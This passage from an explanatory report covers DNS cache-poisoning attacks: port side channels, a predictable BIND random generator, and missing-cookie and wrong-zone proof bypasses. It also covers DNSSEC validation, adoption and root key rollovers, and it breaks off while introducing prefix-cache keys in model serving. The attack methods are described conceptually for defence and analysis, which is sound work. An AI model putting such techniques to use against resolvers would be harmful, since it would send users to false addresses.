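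More than 34% of open resolvers, which answer anyone on the internet, were vulnerable, as were 85% of the popular public services the team tested. ISC's *SAD DNS* described the flaw as "really an operating system vulnerability" that exposed resolvers. Linux developers made the limit unpredictable, starting with version 5.10 according to *SAD DNS* by SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain. Operators who could not update could block outgoing error messages, though this made network troubleshooting somewhat harder.

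A year later, Man, Zhou and Qian (2021) described another side channel in *DNS Cache Poisoning Attack*. It used a table in which Linux stores exceptions to its normal routes. A forged network message changed the table only if it contained the right port, and the attacker could detect the change afterwards. This weakness had existed for over a decade. It affected about 38% of open resolvers when counted by the addresses that users contact, and about 14% when counted by the addresses that send queries to authoritative servers. Li and colleagues list a 2024 side channel that used malformed packets and let an attack finish within a second.

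In both Linux cases, the resolver chose its port properly, but an attacker could learn the port through something the resolver shared with strangers. *Cross User/App Network Attacks* (2026) extends the idea to programs on one computer. A malicious program with no special privileges can work out which port the computer's own DNS client is using and help a remote attacker forge the reply. The attack endangers only the users of that machine.

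### The return of the birthday attack

Merging identical questions had kept D at 1 since about 2002. Li and colleagues found that this defence was undermined by a DNS extension that lets a query include part of the user's network address, so that an authoritative server can return the address of a nearby machine. Some resolvers did not merge identical questions if the user addresses differed. An attacker could therefore make them send many queries for one name at once, each from a different port, and a forged reply could match any of these queries.

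These resolvers accepted replies that left out the user's address, when they should have rejected any reply that didn't repeat it. Li and colleagues trace this to the extension's standard, which treats such replies as valid because many servers don't support the extension. They judged 18 of 22 widely used DNS programs vulnerable. Their attacks on four of these succeeded in all 20 attempts, in 358 seconds on average. They also surveyed the internet and found that 365,000 open resolvers were vulnerable, or 15% of those tested, as were products from 16 router makers and 14 of 45 public DNS services. They advised developers to check the address in the reply and to merge queries to servers that don't support the extension.

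The fault arose when developers made answers depend on who was asking. The old defence detected duplicate questions only when they were identical, so each new detail in the question gave the attacker another way to create duplicates that it missed.

### A predictable generator in BIND

A computer usually produces "random" numbers with a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that calculates each number from a hidden internal state. Some generators are designed so that nobody can work out the state from the output, but others are designed only for speed and an even spread of values. Hubert and van Mook warned in 2009 that, with a weak generator, an attacker who sees several values in a row can easily predict the next.

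BIND used a fast random number generator to choose both the transaction ID and the source port. It used the same generator to shuffle the records in its replies, which spreads visitors across a site's machines. Anyone who queried BIND could see the order of those records. Ben-Simhon and Klein showed that an ordinary user could recover the generator's state from that order and then predict the port and transaction ID of a coming query, without operating an authoritative server. The number of combinations an attacker had to try, P·I in the formula, fell from billions to a handful.

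In the main tests, the attack succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts, depending on the BIND version and the method, and usually needed no more than four forged replies. When other users sent 10,000 uncached queries a second, the most robust method still succeeded more than 94% of the time, but another failed completely. The forged reply had to arrive before the genuine one, so an attacker close to the resolver had an advantage.

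There is little evidence from resolvers in real use. Ben-Simhon and Klein tested predictions, without sending any forged replies, on four open resolvers that belonged to other people. The predictions worked on three. On the fourth, they got the transaction ID right in nine of ten attempts but the port wrong every time, apparently because an address translator had changed it. Address translators can thus hide predictable ports, although they can also weaken well-randomized ones. Ben-Simhon and Klein did not measure what share of resolvers was vulnerable, but they cite a 2011 estimate that BIND accounted for about 42% of resolvers.

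ISC's *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025) disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-40780 on 22 October, with a severity of 8.6. ISC disclosed the flaw in BIND's handling of unrequested records on the same day, with the same severity. CVE-2025-40780 affected versions in four branches, from 9.16 to 9.21. ISC knew of no attacks and no workaround. The new versions use a generator designed for security, and ISC also removed the random ordering of records from the development branch.

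Klein reported predictable transaction IDs in BIND in 2007, and BIND's developers fixed them. Eighteen years later, he and Ben-Simhon could predict the port as well. The values looked random, so neither the formula nor a count of the ports in use would have revealed the problem.

### Further checks on replies

**Mixed-case queries.** DNS ignores capitalisation when it looks up a name, but most servers copy the question into the reply exactly as they received it. A resolver can therefore capitalise letters at random, as in wWw.eXAmple.cOm, and reject a reply with a different pattern. Engineers call this 0x20 encoding. Each letter doubles the number of combinations, so the 13 letters of www.example.com multiply the attacker's work by 8,192, while a short name gains little. The method helps only against attackers who must guess the capitalisation. An attacker who forges the second fragment of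 a reply doesn't have to, because that fragment does not contain the question.

Some authoritative servers mishandle mixed case, which discouraged its use. In 2020 Man and colleagues found that only two of the 16 public DNS services they tested used it by default.

**DNS cookies.** A resolver can add a secret value, called a cookie, to its query, and the authoritative server must return that value in its reply. The server also adds its own value for later exchanges. An off-path attacker sees neither value. Cookies work only if both the resolver and the server support them. Man and colleagues found support in about 5% of open resolvers in 2020, and Ben-Simhon and Klein know of only one major open-source resolver, BIND, that uses cookies by default. They cite one study in which about 20% of 10,000 leading domains supported cookies, and another in which 32% of the authoritative servers for a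 million popular sites supported them.

Because so many servers don't use cookies, a resolver has to accept replies without them unless it has a record that a particular server uses them. Recent versions of BIND kept that record for only 60 seconds. Ben-Simhon and Klein's forged replies failed during that minute, but afterwards BIND accepted a reply with no cookie until another genuine reply renewed the record. The attack succeeded in all ten trials. As with the missing user address in the revived birthday attack, an attacker could avoid the check by leaving out the field.

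**Retrying over TCP.** A resolver can also send its query over TCP, where both computers exchange numbers before any data and keep count of what they send. An off-path attacker would have to guess those numbers too. Hubert and van Mook therefore allow a resolver that receives many wrong replies to abandon the query and repeat it over TCP. Using TCP only in such cases avoids setting up a connection for every lookup.

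Afek and colleagues designed a filter that forces the resolver to switch to TCP after five suspicious packets. If the attacker already knows the port, five guesses at the transaction ID have a 5 in 65,536 chance of success, or 0.0076%, which is the rate they report from their simulations. The filter works well against floods of guesses but less well against the 2025 attack on BIND, where the right reply was usually among the first four. Mitchell noted in 2008 that falling back to TCP also makes denial-of-service attacks easier, since an attacker can send bad replies to force the resolver into extra work.

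During the discussion in August 2008, another engineer proposed that resolvers ask each question twice and compare the answers, since an attacker would have to forge both. Hubert thought this was one of the better options, but not a simple one. Large sites often return different addresses to successive queries to spread their visitors across servers, so two genuine answers may disagree.

### What the higher cost bought

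Randomization lengthened the attack from a few seconds to days of heavy traffic, and resolver operators could adopt it without waiting for anyone else. But resolvers still could not tell whether a record was true. Hubert and van Mook state that their measures do not protect against anyone who can observe or alter the traffic, and most attacks since 2008 have let an off-path attacker learn some of what such an observer would know.

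Paul Vixie wrote two days after the joint release that there was "no reason to expect that udp port randomization is going to last forever". Resolvers still depend on it, but only because developers have kept repairing the places where the port numbers leaked, including home routers, the Linux kernel and the order of records in an ordinary reply. An auditor would not find any of these leaks by reading the code that chooses the port. The same caution applies to the random seeds that some model-serving caches mix into their keys, because a seed's length determines how hard it is to guess only as long as nobody can learn or predict it.

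## Signed DNS records and what they prove

Random ports and transaction IDs help a resolver check that a reply came from the server it queried. With DNSSEC, a zone's owner signs its records so that a resolver can check the records themselves. A resolver that checks these signatures, called a validating resolver, can reject a false address even when the forged reply has the right port and transaction ID.

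A domain's owner computes a digital signature with a private key, which stays secret, and publishes the matching public key in DNS. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. The resolver still has to check whose public key it has, since an attacker who can forge an address can also forge a key.

### Checking one address from the root down

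Resolvers can check example.com's key through com, the zone above it. The com registry publishes a fingerprint of the key, a short value computed from it, and signs the fingerprint with com's own key. In practice, nobody can make a different key with the same fingerprint.

Suppose the office resolver wants the address of www.example.com, and the root, com and example.com are all signed. The resolver sets a flag in its queries to request signatures, and then works down the tree:

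1. It starts with a copy of the root zone's public key, or a fingerprint of it, that came with its software. This trust anchor has to come from outside DNS. The resolver uses it to check the root's signed list of current keys.
2. The root servers supply a fingerprint of com's key. The resolver checks the signature on it with the root's key.
3. The com servers supply com's key. The resolver computes its fingerprint and compares the result with the one from the root.
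4. The com servers also supply a fingerprint of example.com's key, and the resolver checks the signature with com's key.
5. The example.com servers supply their key, which the resolver compares with the fingerprint from com.
6. The resolver uses example.com's key to check the signature on the address.

The resolver caches the keys and fingerprints, so its next lookup under com can begin at step 4. Many owners use two keys, one that signs only the list of keys and another that signs everything else. The parent's fingerprint matches the key that signs the list, so the owner can replace the other key without contacting the registry.

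In Kaminsky's attack, a forged referral could still send the resolver's queries to the attacker's machine, because the server addresses in a referral are not signed. But that machine could not sign an address for www.example.com with the key whose fingerprint is published in com. The resolver would reject its answer, so the attacker could make the lookup fail but could not plant a false address.

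DNSSEC validation requires an unbroken chain of trust from the root to the domain. CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* reports that an October 2026 scan found 1,230 signed domains under .pk whose parent zones held no fingerprint of their keys. A resolver that starts from the root cannot verify that those keys are genuine, so the signatures don't protect its users.

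### When a signature is missing, expired or wrong

| What the resolver finds | What it concludes | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct signatures and fingerprints from the root down | The record is authentic | The address, with a flag showing that the resolver checked it |
| A signed proof that the parent has no fingerprint for the zone | The zone is unsigned | The address, without the flag |
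| A fingerprint in the parent, but a missing, expired or wrong signature below it | Something has gone wrong | An error and no address |

In the last case, the resolver cannot determine whether an attacker removed the signature, a faulty server along the way dropped it, or the owner made a mistake. It withholds the address whatever the cause, so an owner who forgets to renew the signatures makes the domain unreachable for everyone who uses a validating resolver.

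Signatures expire because a genuine record can go out of date. Suppose the owner of example.com moves the website to a new address and a stranger later rents the old one. An attacker who saved the old record could send it to resolvers again, and its signature would still match. The TTL doesn't prevent this because it restarts when the resolver receives the replayed copy. Each signature therefore has fixed start and end times, though the replay can still succeed until the old signature's end time. Resolvers need clocks that are correct to within a few minutes, and owners must re-sign their records regularly.

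### Proving that a name does not exist

An attacker may also want to convince a resolver that a real name does not exist. The domain's owner can't prepare a signed denial for every name someone might ask about, so the owner signs the gaps between existing names.

Suppose example.com contains only three names, which in alphabetical order are example.com, mail.example.com and www.example.com. A signed record called an NSEC record lists www.example.com as the next name after mail.example.com. If someone asks for payroll.example.com, the server returns this record, and the resolver can tell that the name doesn't exist because it would fall between those two. The record also lists the types of data stored at mail.example.com, so it can prove that the name exists but has no record of the requested type.

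Some zones also contain a wildcard, an entry such as *.example.com that supplies an answer for names the owner has not listed. A resolver therefore needs proof both that payroll.example.com is not listed and that no wildcard matches it before accepting that the name does not exist.

Anyone can list all the names in a zone by following its NSEC records from one name to the next. *DNS Security (DNSSEC) Hashed Authenticated Denial of Existence* (Laurie, 2008) describes an alternative, NSEC3, which replaces each name with a hash, a value that is easy to compute from the name but hard to reverse. The zone's owner sorts the hashes and signs the gaps between them. The resolver hashes the name it asked about and checks which gap the result falls into.

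In either version, a record whose gap runs from a to b proves that a name q is absent only if

- a < q < b, using hashes in place of names for NSEC3, and
- the record comes from the zone that would contain q.

The second condition is essential with NSEC3 because the gaps in any zone cover every possible hash except those of names that exist there. An unrelated zone will therefore almost always have a gap that appears to exclude the name in question.

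Resolvers also cache these proofs. SIDN's *Aggressive cache use increases speed and efficiency of validating resolvers* explains that a later standard, RFC 8198, recommends reusing them to answer new queries. Once the office resolver has cached the proof that no names exist between mail and www, it can reply without asking another server that printer.example.com does not exist. This saves traffic, but one wrongly accepted proof can then affect many names. BIND's developers turned the feature off for several versions because of security and performance problems and restored it in version 9.18.1.

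### Proving that a child zone is unsigned

Many domains have no signatures, and a resolver that rejected them all would be useless, so it needs to know whether a zone should have signatures. It can't infer this from the reply, because an attacker would leave the signature out, much as Ben-Simhon and Klein's forged replies to BIND left out the cookie.

A resolver accepts unsigned data from a child zone only after checking proof from the parent zone that the child is unsigned. If example.com is unsigned, the com servers return a signed NSEC or NSEC3 record showing that com holds no fingerprint for it. A large zone may use an NSEC3 option called opt-out, which lets one record cover a gap that may contain many unsigned child zones, so the registry doesn't need a separate record for each.

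Suppose example.com is signed and an attacker sends an unsigned, false address for www.example.com. As long as the resolver has established that com holds a fingerprint of example.com's key, it requires a signature and rejects the reply. But if the attacker can make the resolver accept that com holds no such fingerprint, it treats example.com as an ordinary unsigned domain. The attacker then only has to match the source port and transaction ID and pass the older checks, without breaking or stealing any key.

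### Genuine proofs from the wrong zone

On 16 September 2026, ISC disclosed two flaws in BIND that let a resolver accept proof from the wrong zone. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes ISC's records of both.

In CVE-2026-77119, BIND could accept a validly signed NSEC3 record from an unrelated sibling zone as proof that a child zone was unsigned. The unrelated proofs were already in the cache, according to the title of ISC's record. BIND could then accept a forged unsigned answer for a signed domain. According to The Hacker News' *BIND 9 Update Fixes 14 Flaws, Including an Unauthenticated Crash Over DNS-over-HTTPS* (2026), the attacker also had to be able to inject replies to the resolver's queries. Unpredictable ports would therefore still have hindered an off-path attacker.

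Because of CVE-2026-19941, BIND could accept an NSEC record from outside the zone as proof that no wildcard existed. An attacker could then make a name that depended on a wildcard appear not to exist, which would cut users off from a site rather than send them to a false one. Sources differ on where the attacker must be. ISC's record describes an attacker "at the same or an upstream level of the zone name", while The Hacker News describes one who controls a signed zone and is either on the network path or operating a malicious server that forwards queries.

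ISC rated both flaws Medium, at 5.9 out of 10, with high impact on data integrity but high attack complexity. It found both in internal testing and knew of no workarounds or active exploits. The flaws affected versions as old as 9.11.0. ISC fixed them in 9.20.29 and 9.21.26, but not in the 9.18 branch, which it had stopped supporting in June.

Developers had repaired similar mistakes two months earlier:

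- ISC's *CVE-2026-13321* (2026) describes a flaw, rated High, in which BIND accepted signed NSEC records whose gap ended outside the signer's own zone.
- ISC's *CVE-2026-10723* (2026) describes one in which BIND accepted NSEC3 records from a child zone, which could let an attacker forge authenticated denials. The patch, which AlmaLinux's *import UBI bind-9.18.33-15.el10_2.10* reproduces, rejects a signature unless the signer matches the zone that owns the record. Its author, Evan Hunt of ISC, wrote that this stops a child zone from impersonating its parent and denying the existence of its siblings.
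- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44690* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Unbound, another widely used resolver. The owner of one domain could poison unrelated domains under the same signed parent with unsigned answers. One cause was that Unbound wrote to its cache too early while reusing NSEC proofs. The flaw dates from version 1.7.0, the version that SIDN lists as the first to support such reuse.

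BIND and Unbound accepted statements about one zone that were signed with another zone's key, repeating the error that the bailiwick rule was meant to prevent. A resolver has to check both that the signature is valid and that the signer has authority over the name, for denials as well as for addresses.

### The cost of more complicated software

A resolver that does not validate can discard most forged replies after comparing a few numbers, but a validating resolver has to process keys, signatures and proofs from strangers before it knows whether they are genuine. An attacker can exploit this by registering a domain, filling it with DNSSEC records that are hard to process, and asking the resolver to look it up.

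On the same day as the BIND disclosures, NLnet Labs, the Dutch organisation that maintains Unbound, disclosed a critical flaw in Unbound's validator, CVE-2026-81642. The Hacker News' *Critical Unbound DNSSEC Validator Flaw Could Allow RCE via a Malicious DNS* (2026) reports that the flaw affected every version before 1.26.1. When computing a key's fingerprint, Unbound could write beyond its allocated memory. An attacker who controlled a malicious zone and could query the resolver might crash it or possibly run their own code on it. NLnet Labs rated the severity 9.1 and reported no exploitation. It did not say whether switching off validation would protect a resolver.

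An attacker who runs code on a resolver is worse than one who poisons a single entry, because they can change any answer the resolver gives to users who don't check signatures themselves.

A limit on validation work, added to prevent overload, has also introduced a more dangerous flaw. An NSEC3 proof can require many hash calculations, so NLnet Labs introduced a limit in Unbound 1.19.1. When Unbound reaches the limit, it pauses and copies the replies it is working on so that it can continue later. NLnet Labs' *CVE-2026-33278* explains that a mistake in this copying let attackers cause denial of service and possibly run their own code. Thessalonikefs (2026), in *Unbound*, announced the fix in May and rated the flaw Critical. The same release fixed another flaw, described in NLnet Labs' *CVE-2026-42923*, that made one part of the validator ignore the limit and so left it open to overload.

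BIND checked every signature attached to an answer, even those it didn't need, so a zone with many valid but unnecessary signatures could waste a lot of processor time. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11605* (2026) reproduces ISC's description of this flaw, which has a severity of 7.5. The September disclosures included a related flaw involving large numbers of invalid records, although BIND's default limits reduced its effect. The proof that a child zone is unsigned could also crash BIND. ISC's *CVE-2026-13204* (2026) describes this failure, which occurred when the parent had both NSEC and NSEC3 records but a signature for only one type.

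ISC has since begun to remove features that few people need. In November, Surý (2026) announced in *Upcoming changes to ANY and RRSIG query processing in BIND 9* that BIND would reject queries for signatures alone. These signatures are useless without the records they cover, and a resolver could not validate or cache them separately. Users can still request signatures together with the records.

### Origin and truth

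A valid signature shows that someone with the zone's key published the record and that nobody has altered it since. The record may still be wrong, and the machine at the address may be unsafe. For example, an honest owner can sign a mistyped address, and a criminal can register a domain that resembles a bank's, sign its records correctly and pass every check.

The person holding a domain's signing key may not be its rightful owner. Owners usually send their public keys to the registry through an account with a registrar, the company that sold them the domain. An attacker who takes over that account can submit a different key, and the registry will sign its fingerprint. An attacker who steals the owner's private key can sign records without taking over the account. DNSSEC also signs records without encrypting them, so anyone on the network path can read them.

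The same limit would apply to the documentation that the hospital's assistant reads. A signature could show that the documentation came from the messaging supplier, but not that its instructions were correct or safe to follow.

### The link between the resolver and the user

Usually the resolver checks the signatures, not the user's computer. The computer runs a small DNS client that sends queries to the resolver and receives an address with the flag described above. The DNS client in Windows 7, for example, could read the flag but could not validate records itself.

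The flag is an unsigned bit in the reply, so anyone who can alter traffic between the resolver and the user can change the address and leave the flag set. A dishonest or compromised resolver can do the same. Users who don't validate records themselves therefore have to trust both the resolver's operator and the connection to it, even if the resolver checked the record carefully. The risk is greater with a public resolver across the internet than with one on the office network, though an attacker inside the office may still be able to interfere.

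An encrypted connection, such as DNS over TLS, prevents others from changing the reply on its way to the user, but the user still has to trust the resolver. To avoid this, the user's computer has to obtain the signatures and verify the chain from the root key itself. It can set a flag that tells the resolver to leave the checking to the client. It can then reject a false record for a signed domain, whether the record came from the resolver or from someone on the network.

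## Why randomization was adopted quickly and signing slowly

DNSSEC protects a domain far better than random source ports do. Yet most resolver operators adopted random ports within about a year of the 2008 patch, while the great majority of .com names remain unsigned almost thirty years after the first DNSSEC standard. DNSSEC requires more parties to cooperate before anyone benefits.

### Who had to act

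| | Random source ports | DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The resolver's operator | The domain's owner, the parent zone and the resolver's operator |
| What the first to act gains | Harder forgery for every name its users look up | Nothing until the others act |
| Likely cost of a mistake | Slow or blocked queries, which the operator can see and fix | The domain disappears for users of validating resolvers |

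Dagon, Antonakakis and colleagues noted in *Recursive DNS Architectures and Vulnerability Implications* that fixes confined to resolvers had proved easier to adopt than those that also required new authoritative servers. Ozment and Schechter described DNSSEC as having a "bootstrap problem". People usually adopt a technology when it helps them at once, but DNSSEC helps nobody until enough others have adopted it.

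The vendor of the hospital's AI assistant faces a similar choice. It can add a tenant label to its cache keys on its own. Checking signatures on suppliers' documentation would help only if the suppliers signed it and the search index kept the signatures.

### Patch rates after July 2008

Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, belongs to the registry for .at and could read the query logs of one of its servers. The logs recorded the source port of every query, so they showed which resolvers had changed their behaviour. Lendl and Kaplan (2008), in *Patching Nameservers*, gave each Austrian resolver a daily score:

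score = (port changes / queries) × (different ports / min(queries, 65,536))

A resolver that sends 100 queries from one port scores 0, and one that uses a new port every time scores 0.99. The second factor keeps the score low when two unpatched resolvers share an address translator. They may seem to change ports with every query, but they use only two ports between them, so 100 queries score about 0.02. Lendl and Kaplan counted a resolver as patched if its average rose from below 0.2 to above 0.8. They did not test whether the ports were predictable, so a resolver with a weak random number generator could still score well.

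The results below cover resolvers that appeared in the logs on most days. They combine the first report with the figures from Lendl's (2008) update to *Patching Nameservers*, published four days later.

| | Resolvers, to 21 July | Resolvers, to 27 July | Queries, to 21 July | Queries, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ports from the start | 12% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Patched | 15% | 20% | 28% | 36% |
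| Unpatched | 66% | 62% | 50% | 42% |
| Partial or unclear | 8% | 6% | 15% | 16% |

Busy resolvers improved faster, and some of Austria's largest internet providers patched. Lendl and Kaplan still called the outlook "grim" because working attack code was already public.

Other counts from the period differ because they cover different resolvers. In *Statistics from Austria*, Sid Faber put the share that was not vulnerable at about 65%, but he warned that his data did not necessarily represent the whole internet. Dagon and colleagues probed 0.9 million open resolvers in ten countries in the months after the patch. About 57% always used the same port, 2% rotated through ports in order, and 41% showed no pattern and had presumably been patched. They did not count the users behind each resolver, so an abandoned machine had the same weight as a large provider's resolver.

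Attacks gave operators a reason to adopt randomization quickly. According to a timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers, the press reported on 30 July that someone had poisoned an AT&T name server and that the victims included the person who wrote the first published attack code. In early August, Dagon and colleagues found thousands of false records for banks and popular websites in open resolvers, although they could not prove that the attackers had used Kaminsky's method.

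Even this fix sometimes needed more than one person's cooperation. Some companies had several layers of firewalls that let DNS queries out only from port 53, so a patched resolver could not work until someone changed every layer. A year after the disclosure, Computerworld reported that most network engineers had patched their servers, but gave no percentage.

### How far DNSSEC has spread

DNSSEC adoption has to be measured twice, once for the resolvers that check signatures and once for the domains that have them.

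In September 2026, CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover* reported a DNSSEC validation rate of 53% for Africa, based on data from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the DNS root. Ghana was near 98% and Nigeria around 60%. Separate measurements by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, broadly supported the two countries' figures.

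According to undated figures from Verisign, which runs .com and .net, about 4% of .com names and 5% of .net names are signed. More than half of names in the Dutch, Czech, Norwegian and Swedish country domains are signed. In 2023, google.com, amazon.com and microsoft.com were unsigned.

A lookup is protected only if the name is signed and the user's resolver validates. If signing and validation were independent, the protected share would be the product of their rates. With Africa's 53% validation rate and .com's 4% signing rate, that is about 2% of lookups. The true share depends on which names people look up, since popular names may be signed more or less often than others. Neither side has had much reason to move first, because a provider that starts validating gains nothing for the 96% of .com names that are unsigned, and signing a name doesn't protect users whose resolvers don't validate.

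### What held signing back

For years, DNS operators had no workable signing system to adopt. Engineers published a DNSSEC standard in 1997 and revised it in 1999, but by 2001 they knew it could not serve the whole internet. A zone owner who changed a key had to send all of the zone's signed data to the parent zone and get new signatures back. Changing com's own key would have meant sending out about 22 million records. The current design, published in 2005, requires the parent zone to hold only a fingerprint of the key. The root had no usable signatures until July 2010, and com was not linked to them until 2011.

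Signing also requires the owner to keep renewing signatures, because a domain whose signatures have expired is unreachable through validating resolvers. Users who can't load the site may well blame their internet provider, since it still loads for a neighbour whose provider doesn't validate. The provider then gets complaints about somebody else's mistake, which is a reason not to turn validation on.

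Changing a signing key requires several companies to coordinate. Suppose the owner of example.com moves its DNS service to a new host, which signs the records with a new key. The com registry still publishes the old key's fingerprint, so validating resolvers reject the new records. To avoid this, the owner has to arrange an overlap between the two hosts, or have the registrar remove the fingerprint and wait for cached copies to expire before moving. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* identifies this work, and the lack of automation for it, as a bigger obstacle than DNSSEC's reputation.

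Domain owners see little benefit from signing. They can't see when a resolver rejects a forged reply, and browsers don't show visitors that a domain is signed. Chrome once accepted website certificates backed by DNSSEC but later dropped the feature, and Firefox's developers rejected a proposal to add similar support.

### Web encryption as a substitute

Web encryption already exposes many false addresses. If a poisoned cache sends a browser to an attacker's machine, the machine must present a certificate for the name the user typed and prove that it holds the matching private key. An attacker who controls only the DNS reply can't do that, so the browser shows a warning instead of the page. The user can't reach the real site, but won't give the attacker a password unless they ignore the warning. This works even if neither the domain's owner nor the resolver's operator has adopted DNSSEC.

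Encryption protects less well elsewhere. Mail servers often deliver messages without requiring a valid certificate, so a false mail record can still divert the messages. Web encryption also doesn't help against an attacker who has fooled a certificate authority, which issues certificates, by poisoning the lookup it uses to check applicants.

DNSSEC can protect the DNS lookup that a certificate authority makes before it issues a certificate. If the domain is signed and the authority validates signatures, the authority will reject a forged record. This protects all of the domain's visitors, including those whose resolvers don't validate signatures. The domain's owner then needs only the certificate authorities to validate, not thousands of internet providers.

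### The dispute over DNSSEC's value

The best-known case against DNSSEC is Thomas Ptacek's 2015 essay "Against DNSSEC". Ptacek, the engineer who had doubted BIND's repairs in 1997, argued that secure protocols already assume DNS lookups can't be trusted, so DNSSEC is an expensive answer to a problem they have solved. Critics also cite the website IANIX's list of DNSSEC outages since 2009. The recent flaws in validating software strengthen their case, because code needed only for DNSSEC exposed some resolvers to crashes and possibly to takeover.

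In CircleID's *Common Beliefs About DNSSEC Put to the Test* (2026), Barbara Jantzen of deSEC, a non-profit that promotes DNSSEC, argues that critics still rely on these two sources although the protocol, its tools and operators' habits have improved. More than 60 people in the industry endorsed her reply. She says that the IANIX list is not transparent, and that relative figures and causes would be more useful than a bare list of failures. In an earlier article, she and Roy Arends, a DNS engineer at ICANN, blamed slow adoption partly on DNSSEC's bad image, which the actual failures could not fully explain.

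Jantzen is right that a list of outages doesn't reveal the risk to an average signed domain, since it doesn't include how many domains are signed. But the benefit of signing hasn't been measured either, because nobody has a count of the attacks that DNSSEC prevented. Better tools also don't answer Ptacek's main objection, which depends on how much harm comes from diversions that get past web encryption, chiefly through misdirected email and wrongly issued certificates. A shop whose customers only use its website may gain little from signing, while a company that receives confidential email has more to gain.

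### What raised adoption

Adoption rose fastest where one organisation could decide for many others. Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers validate by default, so their users get the checks without doing anything. Ghana's 98% validation rate probably also reflects decisions by a few large operators, since hardly any users would choose validation themselves.

To encourage signing, the Dutch and Swedish registries gave registrars a discount on signed names, which made it worthwhile for a registrar to automate signing for all its customers. More than half of the names under .nl and .se are now signed. The discounts may not be the only reason, but they gave registrars a benefit that did not depend on how many resolvers validated signatures.

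Signing the parent zone alone achieves much less. CircleID reported that after Pakistan's .pk gained DNSSEC, a scan of 158,561 domains on 11 October 2026 found one that fully validated. ICANN made DNSSEC compulsory for new generic top-level domains in 2014, but that rule doesn't require the owners of names under them to sign.

### Replacing the root key

Every validating resolver needs a current copy of the root's public key. When ICANN replaces that key, each resolver must have the new one before a fixed date, or it will start to reject genuine records. The root has no parent zone to publish a fingerprint of its key, so ICANN publishes the new key in the root zone and signs it with the old one. A resolver that updates itself accepts the new key only after finding it there for at least 30 days. An operator can also install the key by hand or receive it in a software update.

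ICANN planned to replace the root key-signing key (KSK) for the first time on 11 October 2017, but postponed the change after confusing signals about which keys resolvers trusted, according to its *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). It made the change exactly a year later. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption, and APNIC Labs quoted ICANN as saying it had heard of only two internet providers with outages around that time.

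The next replacement took eight years, although a root key nominally lasts five. Slides from NOG.fi, a meeting of Finnish network operators, explain the delay. The pandemic kept the people who attend the key ceremonies from travelling in 2020 and 2021. ICANN generated a key in 2023 and then abandoned it because the hardware that stored it was reaching the end of its life. ICANN generated another key in 2024, which appeared in the root zone in January 2025.

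Before the switch to the new root key, two measurements of readiness differed sharply. ICANN said in July 2026 that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their trusted keys to the root servers had adopted the new key. These reports don't show how many people use each resolver. *Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026) describes tests run in users' browsers through online advertisements. In April, fewer than 20% of users behind validating resolvers appeared to have the new key. Even among users whose resolvers seemed to support the test, slightly fewer than half did.

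Huston thought this was improbable and suspected the test method, which relied on resolvers deliberately returning an error. A user's computer often responds to an error by querying another resolver, which hides the result. When he added another test, the share that appeared to trust the new key fell from 17% to 12%, while only 7% clearly reported that they did not trust it.

The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. ICANN had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them. It will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. The absence of widespread failures suggests that the resolvers' own reports were much more accurate than the browser test.

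The failures that occurred involved software nobody had updated. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* cites an administrator who reported that validating mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, which left email undelivered. An owner of an ASUS router reported that its firmware contained only the old key. Failures could also be delayed, because resolvers may cache the old signed list of keys for up to two days. Google's resolver was still returning that list at first.

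### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the private keys behind today's DNSSEC signatures. Encrypted messages are already at risk because an attacker can record them now and decrypt them later, but a DNS signature only has to resist forgery while resolvers still trust its key. Huston therefore saw no immediate need to change most DNSSEC keys, which owners normally use for months or for a year or two. He made an exception for the root key, because the first two each stayed in service for about eight years. His argument covers only quantum computers. A mathematical weakness that ordinary computers could exploit would endanger short-lived keys too.

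ICANN's next planned change is to replace RSA, the root key's present signing method, with ECDSA, a method based on elliptic curves. According to Domain Brief, ICANN intends to generate the ECDSA key in 2027 and retire RSA in 2029. ECDSA signatures are shorter than RSA's, but a large quantum computer could forge both. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) records 12 public comments on the plan, ranging from broad support to technical concerns, and Domain Brief reports that ICANN will carry it out unchanged. If the new key lasts as long as its predecessors, it will still be in use in the mid-2030s.

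The main difficulty with the replacements is their size. By September 2026, the official list of DNSSEC algorithms included one post-quantum method, ML-DSA-44, as optional for both signing and validation, though its specification for DNSSEC was still a draft. An ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the common form of ECDSA. One signature is therefore almost twice the 1,232 bytes that operators recommend for a whole reply, and an NSEC3 proof that a name does not exist can need four signatures. Servers would have to send such replies over TCP, which takes more work, or in fragments, which would again allow a kind of forgery that operators have worked for years to prevent.

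The bootstrap problem would also return. A resolver that supports none of a zone's signing methods treats the zone as unsigned, so if an owner switched entirely to ML-DSA-44 today, users whose resolvers don't support it would lose protection.

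## Exact-match caches in model serving and colliding keys

A DNS resolver finds a cached record by comparing the name, type and class in full. Many model-serving caches also require an exact match, but a prompt can run to thousands of words, so most compare short values computed from the text. If two different prompts produce the same value, the server reuses one prompt's results for the other.

### How a prefix cache builds its keys

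A language model processes text as tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words. For each token it computes intermediate results, which it uses again when it writes the reply. These results depend only on the token and those before it, so a server can reuse them for another prompt that begins with the same tokens.

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how that serving program finds the shared part. It cuts the prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and gives each full block a cache key. A hash function, which turns input of any length into a number of fixed length, computes the key from

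- the key of the previous block,
- the tokens in the block, and
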